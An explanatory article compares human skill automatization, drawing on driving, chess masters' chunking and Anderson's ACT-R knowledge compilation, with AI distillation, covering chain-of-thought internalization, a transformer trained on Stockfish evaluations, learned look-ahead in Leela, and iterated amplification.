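# Human skill automatization as an analogy for distillation in AI

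## What is being compared when distillation is likened to human practice?

Skill automatization, a subject in experimental psychology, is the process by which practice makes a slow, deliberate performance fast and less dependent on thought. Distillation is a machine learning technique that trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger or slower process (the teacher). AI researchers now often describe distillation in terms of human practice.

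Human practice and distillation can both turn a task that took many steps into one that takes few, with the steps no longer visible to an observer. A learner driver at first works through clutch, gear, mirror and handbrake one at a time, and cannot hold a conversation while she does it. Some years later she talks to a passenger as she drives to work. Similarly, a language model multiplying 17 by 16 can write out that 17 × 10 is 170, that 17 × 6 is 102, and that the two sum to 272. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. After further training on questions paired with answers alone, the same model may write 272 at once.

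### From stating the steps to driving

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of knowledge a driver can have. Declarative knowledge consists of facts and instructions she can state, such as that the clutch goes down before the gear lever moves. Procedural knowledge is the ability to drive, which she may be unable to explain. In *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, Conway-Smith and West (2023) distinguish the two by their relation to working memory, the small store of whatever a person has in mind at the moment. Declarative knowledge can enter this store, while procedural knowledge acts on the store's contents from outside and cannot be inspected.

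The classic evidence that a skill can improve without memory of the practice comes from the patient H.M., whose brain surgery left him unable to form new memories of events. He got better at drawing while looking in a mirror over several sessions, though he didn't remember having done it before. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, think that textbooks have drawn too much from this. H.M. forgot between sessions, but within a session he could still have worked out a strategy and followed it. In later mirror experiments, such strategies account for over 90% of the learning, as measured by where people say they are aiming.

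Tsay and colleagues also distinguish two things that can both look like procedural knowledge. When an experimenter rotates the cursor on a screen by 45° relative to the hand, people learn to correct for it. If they are then told to drop any strategy and reach straight for the target, their hands still veer by about 15–25°. This remainder is a recalibration that people never put into words and can't switch off. The rest of the correction began as a deliberate aim. With repetition it too becomes quick and effortless, but given enough time a person can still report and override it. The practised strategy is the better match for distillation from written reasoning, because only the strategy started in a slow, stated form.

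The usual reference for the whole course of learning is a three-stage scheme that Paul Fitts and Michael Posner published in 1967. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) applies it to new drivers. In the cognitive stage, the learner acquires explicit knowledge of what to do, and perhaps of how to do it under simple conditions. In the associative stage, she works on the details and their order while conditions vary. In the autonomous stage, which comes only after long practice, she responds without conscious thought. The stages overlap, and learners seem to go through them much faster for some parts of driving than for others. Most novices can handle the vehicle after about six hours, but safety improves most steeply over the first six months and 1,000 miles of driving alone. New drivers in the interview study *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of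 driving?* (2018) reported that even steering and gear-changing kept getting smoother and less demanding during those three months.

The scheme also covers mental work. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2019) describes Tenison and Anderson's model of arithmetic practice, in which people first compute the answer, later retrieve it from memory, and finally just make the correct hand movement when they recognise the problem. Arithmetic practice is much closer than driving to the example of the language model and its 272.

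The stage model is weak as a theory, though. *C-SMB 2.0* (2023), a review of research on sequences of key presses, calls it "a loose interpretation of everyday observations" and of data on aimed movements. Tsay and colleagues object that it proposes a single progression, when several learning processes can run in parallel, and that it describes the stages without explaining how learners move from one to the next.

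The end state is automaticity, and Moors (2016) calls the transition into it automatization. Psychologists often define an automatic process as unconscious, unintended, impossible to stop once it has begun, and requiring no attention. *Automaticity revisited* (2015) gives this list but agrees with Moors and De Houwer that the features need not all be present together. An experienced driver, for example, intends to change lane even though the steering takes hardly any of her attention. A comparison with networks therefore needs to specify which feature it relies on. A distilled model is fast in the sense that it produces fewer tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) before its answer, but this doesn't show whether the answer is hard to suppress. Attention as a limited resource has no obvious counterpart in a network, because a single pass over a given text takes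 the same amount of computation before and after training.

### Three uses of one word

Training adjusts a network's weights, which are numerical settings. People use the word "distillation" for several quite different ways of guiding that adjustment with a teacher's outputs.

Standard distillation uses two separate networks. A large one might assign a photograph 80% to "wolf" and 15% to "husky", and a smaller one, the student, is trained until its percentages nearly match. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* that this became common as networks grew. The student takes less computing power to run because it is smaller, and neither network need reason step by step. The nearest human parallel would be an apprentice copying a master, which has little to do with practice.

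Trace distillation trains the student model to write out the teacher's reasoning. A small model trained on thousands of worked multiplications, for example, learns to write out the working itself. Like a pupil in the cognitive stage of learning a skill, it has learned a method but still has to go through every step.

The version that resembles automatization drops the reasoning. Yu and colleagues take one language model, have it reason at length about questions that come without an answer key, throw the reasoning away, and train the same model to give the final answer directly. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, call this kind of change internalization and define it exactly. Write h_θ(x) for what a network with weights θ outputs on input x in one pass, and P(h_θ)(x) for the final output of a slow procedure that calls the same network many times.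 New weights θ′ internalize the procedure if

h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x) for every input x,

and if the left side takes less time to compute than the right. For a chain of thought, T passes over an ever longer text shrink to one pass over the question. Slow and fast versions here belong to the same class of network, which Tsilivis and colleagues liken to the reconfiguration of a single brain, and they set it apart on that ground from distillation between different models. Equality on every input is of course an ideal. How near a trained network comes to it is something to measure.

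The meaning of "distillation" keeps broadening. It can refer to training a model to replace a branching search with a single chain of thought, which reduces the number of steps but doesn't eliminate them. *Program Distillation* (2026) uses the term for turning a language model's ability into ordinary programs that run without a model.

### The System 1 and System 2 labels

AI papers that make the comparison usually borrow the terms System 1 and System 2 from psychology. System 1 means fast, associative, automatic thinking, and System 2 means slow, effortful, rule-based thinking. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Sloman argued for two systems of reasoning in 1996, based on cases where people recognise that a rule gives one answer but still intuitively favour another, and Stanovich and West introduced the numbered names. Readers outside psychology mostly know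 the terms from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

For language models, Yu and colleagues define System 1 as producing the response directly and System 2 as any method that generates intermediate tokens first. Human thinking doesn't divide so clearly. Conway-Smith and West reject the assumption that every mental function belongs wholly to one system or the other. On their account, slow reasoning itself relies on fast automatic rules, and both kinds of thinking need working memory. Some psychologists describe learning a skill as moving operations from System 2 to System 1. That describes the start and end of the process fairly well but doesn't specify what has moved.

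Several papers explicitly make the comparison with practice. *ThinkSum* (2022) says that repeated use compresses System 2 functions into System 1 intuitions, much as large models do directly what smaller ones could not do even by iterating. This analogy is loose, since the large model is not the small one after practice. *CogniDual Framework* (2024) asks whether a model can internalize its own chain of thought through self-training, as people do when they acquire a skill. Yu and colleagues give the example of driving to work, which takes planning on the first day before repetition "compiles" it into the subconscious. Tsilivis and colleagues begin with a teenager who learns pedals, clutch and steering separately before combining them. They add that doing things automatically can make people more prone to mistakes when conditions vary.

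### Why iterated amplification depends on distillation

Amplification makes a system more capable by using more computation, for instance by giving it more time or copies of itself to consult. Paul Christiano's proposal of iterated amplification alternates this with distillation. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents iterated amplification as a way to train AI on tasks that no human can perform or judge unaided, such as managing the security of a large computer network.

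OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives an example from computer security. Suppose an AI assistant started with questions as small as whether a line in a log file is suspicious, and can now answer fairly narrow security questions. A person wants to work out how to defend a collection of servers and routers. In the amplification step, she splits the question into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, gives each part to a copy of the assistant, and combines the replies into an overall answer. In the distillation step, the assistant trains on this question and answer, along with many other such pairs, until it can give answers of about that quality by itself. In the next round, the person can give the assistant the whole question about servers and routers as one part of a larger question.

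Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a person H working with copies of an assistant X, and X learns to predict the team's answers. The team stays a little ahead of X as X learns to match it. Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2019) adds that if amplification raises ability by a and distillation lowers it by d, a round is worth running only when a is greater than d.

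Distillation has to put whatever a round works out into the assistant's weights, or the next round starts without it. Each copy of the assistant works briefly on one subquestion and retains nothing. The person's way of splitting the problem is also lost. Christiano and colleagues describe it as "discarded as an artifact of training", and they expect the assistant to end up with a procedure that generally does not mirror it. Copies could consult further copies without distillation, but at three subquestions per question, ten levels of splitting would need 3^10, or 59,049, answers at the bottom. An assistant that had absorbed the lower nine levels would need to give only three. Whether copies that work so briefly can ever reach the understanding that takes a person years is disputed. The 2018 experiments could not settle this because they covered five toy algorithmic tasks and used a hand-written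 program in place of the person.

### The analogy as a claim that can fail

The analogy makes four claims: the slow process gets the right answers, training produces a fast process that gives the same answers, the fast process keeps doing so in new cases, and it can then serve as a building block in a larger slow process. Success on one of these does not guarantee the next. Good human practice seems to achieve all four at least some of the time, so the comparison appeals to anyone who hopes to repeat the training in rounds, with each round building on the last.

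Simons-Morton and Ehsani observe that drivers frequently make mistakes without a crash or near miss to alert them, so practice can presumably entrench a bad habit as easily as a good one. Distillation can also entrench errors. For short questions with no answer key, Yu and colleagues have the model try several times and keep the majority answer, which removes erratic mistakes but lets through any error the model makes consistently. Iterated amplification has no outside measure of a good answer, and the standard is implicit in how the person combines the replies.

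A fast process may be unable to reproduce a slow one, even if the slow one makes no mistakes. To multiply in a single pass, a network has to do within its layers the steps it used to write out over several lines of text, and some problems may require more computation than the layers can do. Yu and colleagues report that their method did not work well on complex mathematical reasoning, which they compare to tasks that people cannot do without deliberation.

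A student that matches the teacher on every training question may have learned the procedure, or it may have learned some pattern that agrees with the procedure on those questions. Only unfamiliar cases can separate the two. Tsilivis and colleagues find that as their networks internalize more steps, accuracy falls on out-of-distribution cases, which come from a different source or follow a different pattern than the training cases. A human result from the rotated-cursor experiments looks similar, in that deliberate strategies carry over broadly to new targets while implicit learning carries over only to nearby ones. But that result concerns recalibration rather than strategies that practice has made automatic, so it is suggestive at best.

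One automatic skill can serve as a building block for another by freeing attention, as when a driver who no longer thinks about gears can watch for hazards. Iterated amplification also needs the assistant's fast answers to subquestions to be good, because a person combines them to solve a larger problem. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the training questions to cover every subquestion asked along the way as well as the questions of real interest. An assistant could do well on stock questions about servers and about routers and still be no help to someone who needs to know how a flaw in one exposes the other.

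## How do chess masters and chess networks find a move without calculating?

A chess player can find a move by search or by recognition. When she searches, she works through a sequence in her head, such as taking the bishop, letting her opponent take back, and then giving check. When she recognizes, she sees that the position is of a familiar kind and that a certain move tends to work in it. Most chess programs examine many continuations before each move, but researchers have also trained neural networks that pick a move without examining any. Chess is a good test of the comparison between practice and distillation because people and programs play the same game and can be rated on the same scale, Elo. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91%, with a draw counting as half a win.

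### What masters see in five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began this research in the 1940s by asking players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. Chase and Simon (1973) report in *Perception in Chess* that he found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. If anything, masters considered slightly fewer moves, but they considered good ones, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones. In de Groot's judgement, the former world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

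De Groot also tested players' memory by showing them a position for about five seconds and asking them to rebuild it on an empty board. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares. Players just below master level placed about 72% correctly, and good amateurs about half.

William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test with one master, one good amateur ("Class A" in the American system) and one beginner. They used middle-game positions with 24–26 pieces, endgame positions with 12–15, and scrambled boards made by putting the pieces of a real position on random squares. After seeing a real middle-game position for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On the scrambled boards the ranking disappeared and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master evidently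 didn't have a better memory in general.

Sixteen pieces is well short of de Groot's 23 or 24. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions had lowered the score, because several came from the middle of an exchange of pieces and the master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of these. With nine calmer positions his score rose from 62% to 81%. He recognised four of the nine games within a second, but he scored about the same on those (83%) as on the rest (79%), so he wasn't relying on memory of whole games.

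### Finding the edges of a chunk

The explanation for a master's recall was that the master remembers groups of pieces as single units, or chunks. If short-term memory holds about five units, someone who recalls 20 pieces must be storing about four pieces in each. For example, a master remembers a castled king and the pawns in front of it as one unit, while a beginner remembers them as four or more separate pieces.

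De Groot's results made this plausible but didn't identify the chunks. To identify them, Chase and Simon added a second task, in which players copied a position that stayed in view. A video camera recorded every glance at the original. Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance, so the pieces he places before looking again belong to the same chunk. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance. In the memory task, where there was nothing to glance at, Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks.

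They then checked whether glances and pauses marked the same groups of pieces. For each pair of pieces placed in succession, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the pieces were on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or type. Pairs placed within a glance tended to have several of these relations at once, far more often than by chance, and so did pairs separated by a short pause. The two patterns of relations correlated at 0.89. Pairs separated by a long pause or a new glance had these relations at close to chance rates.

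Of the 77 chunks that the master produced in 14 positions, 60 were ordinary pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. His first chunk in a middle game averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. He also recalled more chunks than the beginner, 7.7 on average against 5.3, which contradicted the prediction that people with the same short-term memory would recall about the same number. Chase and Simon thought that he might have organised chunks into larger groups, or filled in some pieces by guessing where they usually stand.

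### Where the figure of 50,000 comes from

The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words an educated adult knows. Gobet writes in *Chunks* that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin extrapolated this number from a computer simulation. Their program recognised stored patterns on a board and kept pointers to them in a small short-term memory. It recalled positions about as well as a Class A player, and Simon and Gilmartin estimated how many more patterns it would need to match a master.

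Such an estimate can only be rough. In a later simulation, Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, found that recall rose with the logarithm of the number of stored patterns:

P = a + b log N,

where P is the percentage of pieces recalled, N is the number of patterns, and a and b are constants. Common patterns come first, and each later one turns up on fewer boards. Turning the formula round gives N = exp((P − a)/b) for natural logarithms, so a small error in P multiplies the estimate of N.

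Dennis Holding, a psychologist who doubted the chunking account, thought 50,000 chunks was much too high. He suggested that a group of white pieces and the same group in black could count as one chunk, which would halve the number. If a group also counted as the same chunk wherever it stood on the board, the number would fall further.

Gobet and Simon tested this by showing mirror images of real positions to 25 players, five of them masters. Reflection keeps every relation of attack and defence but moves the pieces to other squares. If chunks recorded only the relations, recall should not fall. When left and right were exchanged, masters' recall fell from 77.3% to 62.9% and that of Class A players from 34.5% to 27.5%. The average drop across all players was 10.3 percentage points. The recall of a program that stored each pattern with its exact squares had dropped by 11.4 points.

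The result is strong evidence against the suggestion that chunks ignore location. The evidence against Holding's suggestion that one chunk could serve for both colours is weaker, because exchanging the white and black sides of the board made no reliable difference to the human players. Gobet and Simon nevertheless concluded that 50,000 chunks was not excessive.

### Templates, and what is left on a scrambled board

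The original theory also underestimated how much masters could retain. If a position occupies most of short-term memory, a distracting task should erase it, and a second position should displace it. But *Five Seconds or Sixty?* recounts that masters are relatively insensitive to such interference and can recall several boards shown one after another. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions for five seconds each. Recall declined with each additional board, but experts still remembered more pieces than the theory predicted.

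Their revision adds templates, which are large chunks with a fixed core and slots. The core holds about a dozen pieces, typically from a common opening. The slots hold whatever varies, such as whether a particular bishop has moved, and a player can fill them within seconds. For instance, a master who sees a Caro-Kann Defence position first recognises a few small chunks, which bring the template to mind, and then corrects the details. One template may take hours to learn. Gobet and Simon expect masters to have several thousand templates and Class A players to have few.

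Their 25 players produced chunks of about the predicted size. The largest chunk in a real position averaged 11.2 pieces for masters and 6.2 for Class A players, while on scrambled boards both groups averaged 4.1. Templates also explain the extra chunks in the 1973 experiment, since a master can attach further chunks to a template. Template theory also predicted that the largest chunks would shrink clearly in the mirror-image positions, where templates no longer fit, but they shrank only slightly.

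Chess masters remember scrambled boards slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks long said that their advantage disappears. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than twice in a thousand tries. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had only one master. The advantage is about one piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions, and most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect it. A later meta-analysis looked beyond chess, and the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes experts remembering random material from their own field better than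 non-experts do.

This correction supports the theory, because a scrambled board will contain a few familiar groups by accident, and someone who knows 50,000 patterns will spot more of them than someone who knows 1,000. Gobet and Simon's program showed the same slow improvement on scrambled boards as it learned more patterns from real games. The result is harder to explain if masters remember positions by understanding their meaning, because a scrambled position has no meaning.

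### Recognition or search?

Holding argued in the 1980s that masters are better mainly because they search and evaluate better, and that their memory for positions is largely irrelevant. He and Robert Reynolds had shown players partly randomised positions. Stronger players remembered these no better than weaker ones after a brief look, but they still chose better moves once they had time to think, which familiar patterns can hardly explain.

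Defenders of chunking reply that they never dismissed search. In Chase and Simon's account, recognition supplies good moves, and the player then searches from them. This would explain why de Groot's masters chose better moves than amateurs without searching more. The two sides disagree about how much of the difference between players comes from recognition and how much from search.

Fast games are one way to study how masters find moves without calculating, because they leave little time to search. Bruce Burns reported in 2004 that results in blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. Gobet and Simon estimated in 1996 that Garry Kasparov performed only about 100 points below his tournament rating when he played several masters at once, with much less time per move than his opponents. But when Christopher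 Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program in 2003 to count the blunders of 23 grandmasters, they found that the players made more and larger blunders in rapid games than in slow ones.

These findings are compatible. Burns's figure concerns the ranking of players, which can stay the same while everyone plays worse. It also doesn't isolate recognition, since blitz players still calculate a little and people who calculate quickly may do well at any speed. Kasparov's 100 points also matter, because they lower an expected score from 50% to 36%. Together, the findings suggest that most of a master's advantage is available within seconds, but further thought still prevents mistakes. Researchers can't completely stop a human player from searching, but they can easily turn off a program's search.

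### Did the master once work it out?

Chase and Simon write in their introduction that a chess master does by fast, unconscious perception what he once did by "slow, conscious deductive reasoning". This description fits distillation very well. If it were complete, a master would be the human counterpart of a language model trained to give directly the answers it once reached through chain of thought.

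Their experiment doesn't show this, though, because it compares three people of different strengths at one moment instead of following them as they learn. Studies of how chunks form suggest a simpler origin. *In search of templates* describes two people who knew almost nothing about chess and spent fifteen sessions memorising positions. Their recall and the size of their chunks both followed a power function, growing quickly at first and then more and more slowly. They formed these chunks even though they had no chess reasoning to speed up.

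The program in the mirror-image study learned in a similar way. It fixated on 20 random squares in each position from grandmasters' games and stored the groups of pieces it found within two squares of each. It had no instructions about how to play and worked nothing out, yet the drop in its recall was within about a percentage point of the human drop. Exposure may not be quite enough for people, since a simulation of the two trainees underestimated both how fast they learned and how large their biggest chunks became. But what the simulation lacked could be a trick for memorising rather than a rule about chess.

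Most chunks probably come from seeing a great many positions, rather than from explicit rules that became fast with practice. This matters for the analogy because the best-measured part of chess intuition looks more like what a network learns from ordinary training on examples, yet people often cite chess intuition as the standard example of reasoning turned into reflex.

A chunk is useful in a game only if the player links it to a move, and explicit knowledge may well help form that link. For example, a coach might tell a pupil not to advance the pawns in front of her castled king, or the pupil might calculate her way to a sacrifice and remember it when a similar position comes up. Recall experiments don't measure how these links form, so they don't show how much of a master's choice of move began as explicit reasoning.

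### A network trained on an engine's verdicts

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a searching program's strength a network could learn without doing explicit search. The teacher was Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines. They extracted the positions from 10 million games between people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move, which would take a single machine about 8,864 days to compute.

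The student was a transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models, with 270 million weights. It received a position and a move and learned to predict Stockfish's estimate. Write Q(s, a) for the winning percentage that it predicts for move a in position s. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks

â(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a),

the move with the highest prediction. There are about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so choosing one takes about 30 passes. At no point does the program generate the opponent's replies.

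In blitz games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions and programs don't; the two groups seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The fair comparison with the teacher is a tournament in which the programs all played one another.

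| Program | Searches during play? | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student with 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

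The large student is rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, which would therefore score about nine points in ten games against the student. Stockfish also had little time to calculate. When it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves, it reached a rating of 2935. A larger student did better than a smaller one, but Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether an even larger one would close the gap.

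Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, can be tested without search, which psychologists can't do with people. Its network alone plays at a rating of 2292, and searching with 400 simulations adds 566 points. So a fast process can be very strong and still improve a lot with search. Similarly, grandmasters play well in rapid games but blunder less in slow ones. The comparison is loose, however, because a network's first choice and a grandmaster's first impression may have different strengths.

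Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the student must have generalised rather than merely memorised. But the training games, test games and puzzles all came from Lichess, and the test games were from just one month later. The new positions therefore resembled those in training, which makes them a weaker test of generalisation than positions from outside normal play.

Part of the student network's strength came from the number of moves Stockfish had scored for it. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict only Stockfish's best move, which takes a single pass per position. These solved 65.7% of a smaller set of puzzles, against 83.3% for small networks trained to score every move. The difference appears to come largely from the amount of data, since scoring every move yields roughly 29 training examples per position and predicting the best move yields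 one. A human player, by contrast, makes one move, sees what follows, and rarely learns how the others would have turned out.

The verdicts also left out how quickly a win could be forced. Stockfish reports a forced win as a number of moves to checkmate, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as 100%, so the student's training did not favor a mate in three over a mate in five. The student also had no record of its earlier moves, so in a completely won position it could switch between winning plans until it drew or even lost. For the games on Lichess, if the student's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the researchers had Stockfish choose among them. The play that earned the ratings was therefore not entirely free of search. This failure is a risk wherever a student learns only final answers, because answers that are each correct may not form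 a coherent plan.

In the terms of the previous section, the network is a student copying a different kind of teacher. It never ran Stockfish's search itself, so its training did not speed up something it already did slowly. Leela's training is closer to human practice, because it learns from games against itself in which its own network guides the search, a method from AlphaZero.

### Look-ahead inside a single pass

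A network that doesn't search might still do something like it internally. A transformer processes a position through a stack of layers, each working on the previous layer's output, so it could in principle look a few moves ahead within that stack. Ruoss and colleagues raise this possibility for their own networks. When they varied the number of layers but held the number of weights fixed, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, though four layers did worse than two and going beyond sixteen brought no further gain. Depth could also help for reasons other than internal search.

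*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence by examining the internals of a transformer version of Leela. This network handles each of the 64 squares separately, as a language model handles the words of a sentence, so researchers can see what information it stores at each square. The study used tactical puzzles that have a single best line and would be hard to solve without considering later moves.

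The main technique was activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a puzzle, replaces its internal values for one square with values from a run on a different position, and measures how much the probability of the correct first move drops. The drop was unusually large for squares where later moves of the solution would land. Suppose the solution is a knight check, a forced king move, and then a rook capture on h7. Replacing the values for h7 can make the network less likely to choose the knight check, even though nothing happens on h7 until two moves later.

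Jenner and colleagues also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal values, to name the best move two turns ahead, and it was right 92% of the time. The patching experiments are needed to show that the network's choice depends on this information, because a probe shows only that the information is present. The researchers selected positions that favour look-ahead, so the 92% doesn't measure how often Leela relies on it in an ordinary game. They present the result as proof that learned look-ahead exists.

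*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer sequences of moves. The network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and there is evidence that it represents several alternative lines at once. This look-ahead varies a great deal between positions. Some calculation may therefore survive in compressed form when a network plays fast, limited by its number of layers, rather than being replaced entirely by pattern matching.

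Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies "forgotten" puzzles, whose solution Leela's network favours in its middle layers but drops before the output. To find out whether look-ahead fails in these positions or works but is overridden, the study repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles. It concludes that learned priors, meaning general preferences for moves that usually turn out well, override the look-ahead. Human masters can make a similar mistake when a familiar solution keeps them from seeing a better one.

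## How does a stated rule become a direct response?

A chess master probably learns patterns mostly by seeing positions, but a geometry student starts with a theorem stated in a textbook. She can recite it before she can use it, and after enough exercises she uses it without reciting it. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) proposed a theory of this change that is detailed enough to run as a computer program. The program, ACT, stores facts and production rules in separate memories.

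A production rule pairs a condition with an action, such as "if the goal is to give the plural of 'man', say 'men'". The rule can apply only when its condition matches what is in working memory. A fact can affect behaviour only after a rule retrieves it.

### Following instructions with general rules

In Anderson's theory, a beginner learns only facts about a new skill. She follows the instructions by applying general rules she already has for tasks such as working down a list or checking whether two things match. Anderson calls this interpretation because the instructions are data for these rules, just as a program is data for a computer's interpreter.

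Anderson studied three high school students who had just read a short textbook passage on geometric proofs and had to write a reason beside each line of a proof. The passage listed the acceptable kinds of reason (given facts, definitions, postulates and theorems) but no procedure for choosing one. In his simulation, general rules are enough to get started: take the first line, try the first kind of reason, check whether the line is among the given facts, and if not, try the next kind. All three students had some success straight away, but two of them thought a postulate justified a line whenever its conclusion matched the line, and didn't check its premises.

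Interpretation is flexible but slow. The learner has to retrieve each fact from long-term memory and hold it in working memory while applying the rules to it, and the steps are small because the rules have to suit any task. Anderson saw students repeatedly lose intermediate results and work them out again.

Starting with facts is also safer, because a production rule controls behaviour directly. Anderson imagines telling a gullible child that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. If she turned this straight into a production rule, she would treat every goal as achieved and stop trying to do anything. She could disregard it if she first stored it as a fact, because it would soon contradict what she could see.

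### Building the fact into the rule

Anderson used the term "knowledge compilation" for the change from facts to rules, and divided it into two processes. Proceduralization builds a retrieved fact into a rule, so that applying the rule no longer requires retrieving the fact. Composition merges rules that fire one after another into a single rule.

Anderson's example is dialling a telephone number. One general rule dials the first digit of any number, and another dials the digit after the one just dialled. Composition merges them into a rule that dials two digits, but the caller still has to keep the number in mind. If she often calls Mary, whose number is 432-2815, proceduralization produces the rule "if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3". With more practice, a single rule dials all seven digits. This rule uses almost no working memory, but it can't dial anyone else's number.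 Some people can dial a number they can no longer state. Anderson thinks they have probably forgotten a fact they stopped using, since compilation itself doesn't erase it.

Anderson later abandoned this mechanism. According to *Production Compilation* (Taatgen and Lee, 2003), it lacked empirical support and gave the program too many opportunities to learn faulty rules, some of which sent it into endless loops. Its replacement in ACT-R, the successor to ACT, is production compilation, which combines proceduralization and composition in one operation. In *Why do children learn to say “Broke”?*, Taatgen and Anderson (2002) applied it to children's grammar.

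In ACT-R, a rule can request at most one fact from memory. Often one rule requests a fact and the next rule uses it. Production compilation merges the two into a single rule that contains the fact, so the model no longer has to request it and wait for the retrieval. The merged rule still requests at most one fact, so production compilation can merge it with another rule in the same way.

### A worked example: C + 2

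Alphabet arithmetic is a laboratory task in which people add numbers to letters. C + 2 = E, because E is two letters after C. Suppose that a learner knows the order of the alphabet and, to keep the example short, that she can keep count without retrieving anything from memory. Three rules are then enough:

- **Ask:** If the goal is to go n letters on from L, and n is more than 0, request the letter that follows L.
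- **Step:** If the goal is to go n letters on from L, and memory has supplied M as the next letter, change the goal to going n − 1 letters on from M.
- **Stop:** If the goal is to go 0 letters on from L, answer L.

For C + 2, Ask requests the letter after C, memory supplies D, and Step changes the goal to D + 1. Ask and Step then fire again to reach E, and Stop gives the answer. This takes five rule firings and two retrievals.

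Production compilation can merge Ask and Step with the fact that D follows C:

*If the goal is to go n letters on from C, and n is more than 0, change the goal to going n − 1 letters on from D.*

This rule needs no retrieval and helps with any sum that starts at C. The same merger at the next letter gives a rule that goes from D to E. Merging these two new rules gives a rule that jumps from C to E whenever n is more than 1 and leaves n − 2 letters to go. Merging that with Stop fixes n at 2:

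*If the goal is to go 2 letters on from C, answer E.*

One firing now replaces five firings and two retrievals, but the final rule doesn't give the answer to D + 2 or C + 3, or the letter two before E. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) points out that any part of a stored fact can be used to retrieve it, whereas a rule runs only from its condition to its action. The learner can still work out C + 3 because she keeps her facts and counting rules, and the rule that jumps from C to E would save her some of the counting.

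The older mechanism could have produced a rule that adds 2 to any letter in one step. Taatgen and Lee object to a similar rule for adding any three numbers, because people generally can't do this in one step even with extensive experience. In their account, people compile answers only for cases that come up often, so someone may have a rule for 1 + 2 + 3 but probably not for 9 + 3 + 4. A rule that specific is hard to distinguish from a remembered answer, and psychologists have used alphabet arithmetic to try to tell them apart.

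### How a new rule takes over

A compiled rule gradually replaces the rules it came from. For each rule, ACT-R estimates how likely it is to reach the goal and how long that will take, and it usually chooses the rule with the best estimates. *A model of individual differences in skill acquisition* (Taatgen, 2002) bases a new rule's estimates on those of the rules it came from, then adds a small penalty to the estimated time. The rule for C + 2 would therefore start at a slight disadvantage to counting, even though it is much faster. But the choice is partly random, so the program sometimes uses the new rule anyway. Each use brings the estimated time closer to the time the rule actually takes, until the program rarely counts.

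A new rule doesn't always win this competition. Taatgen and Anderson's program for the English past tense can retrieve a verb's past tense from memory or copy the pattern of another verb stored there. If it copies a regular verb such as "walked", compilation can build the ending into the procedure and produce a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb. The rule is general because compilation fixed only the ending, not the verb.

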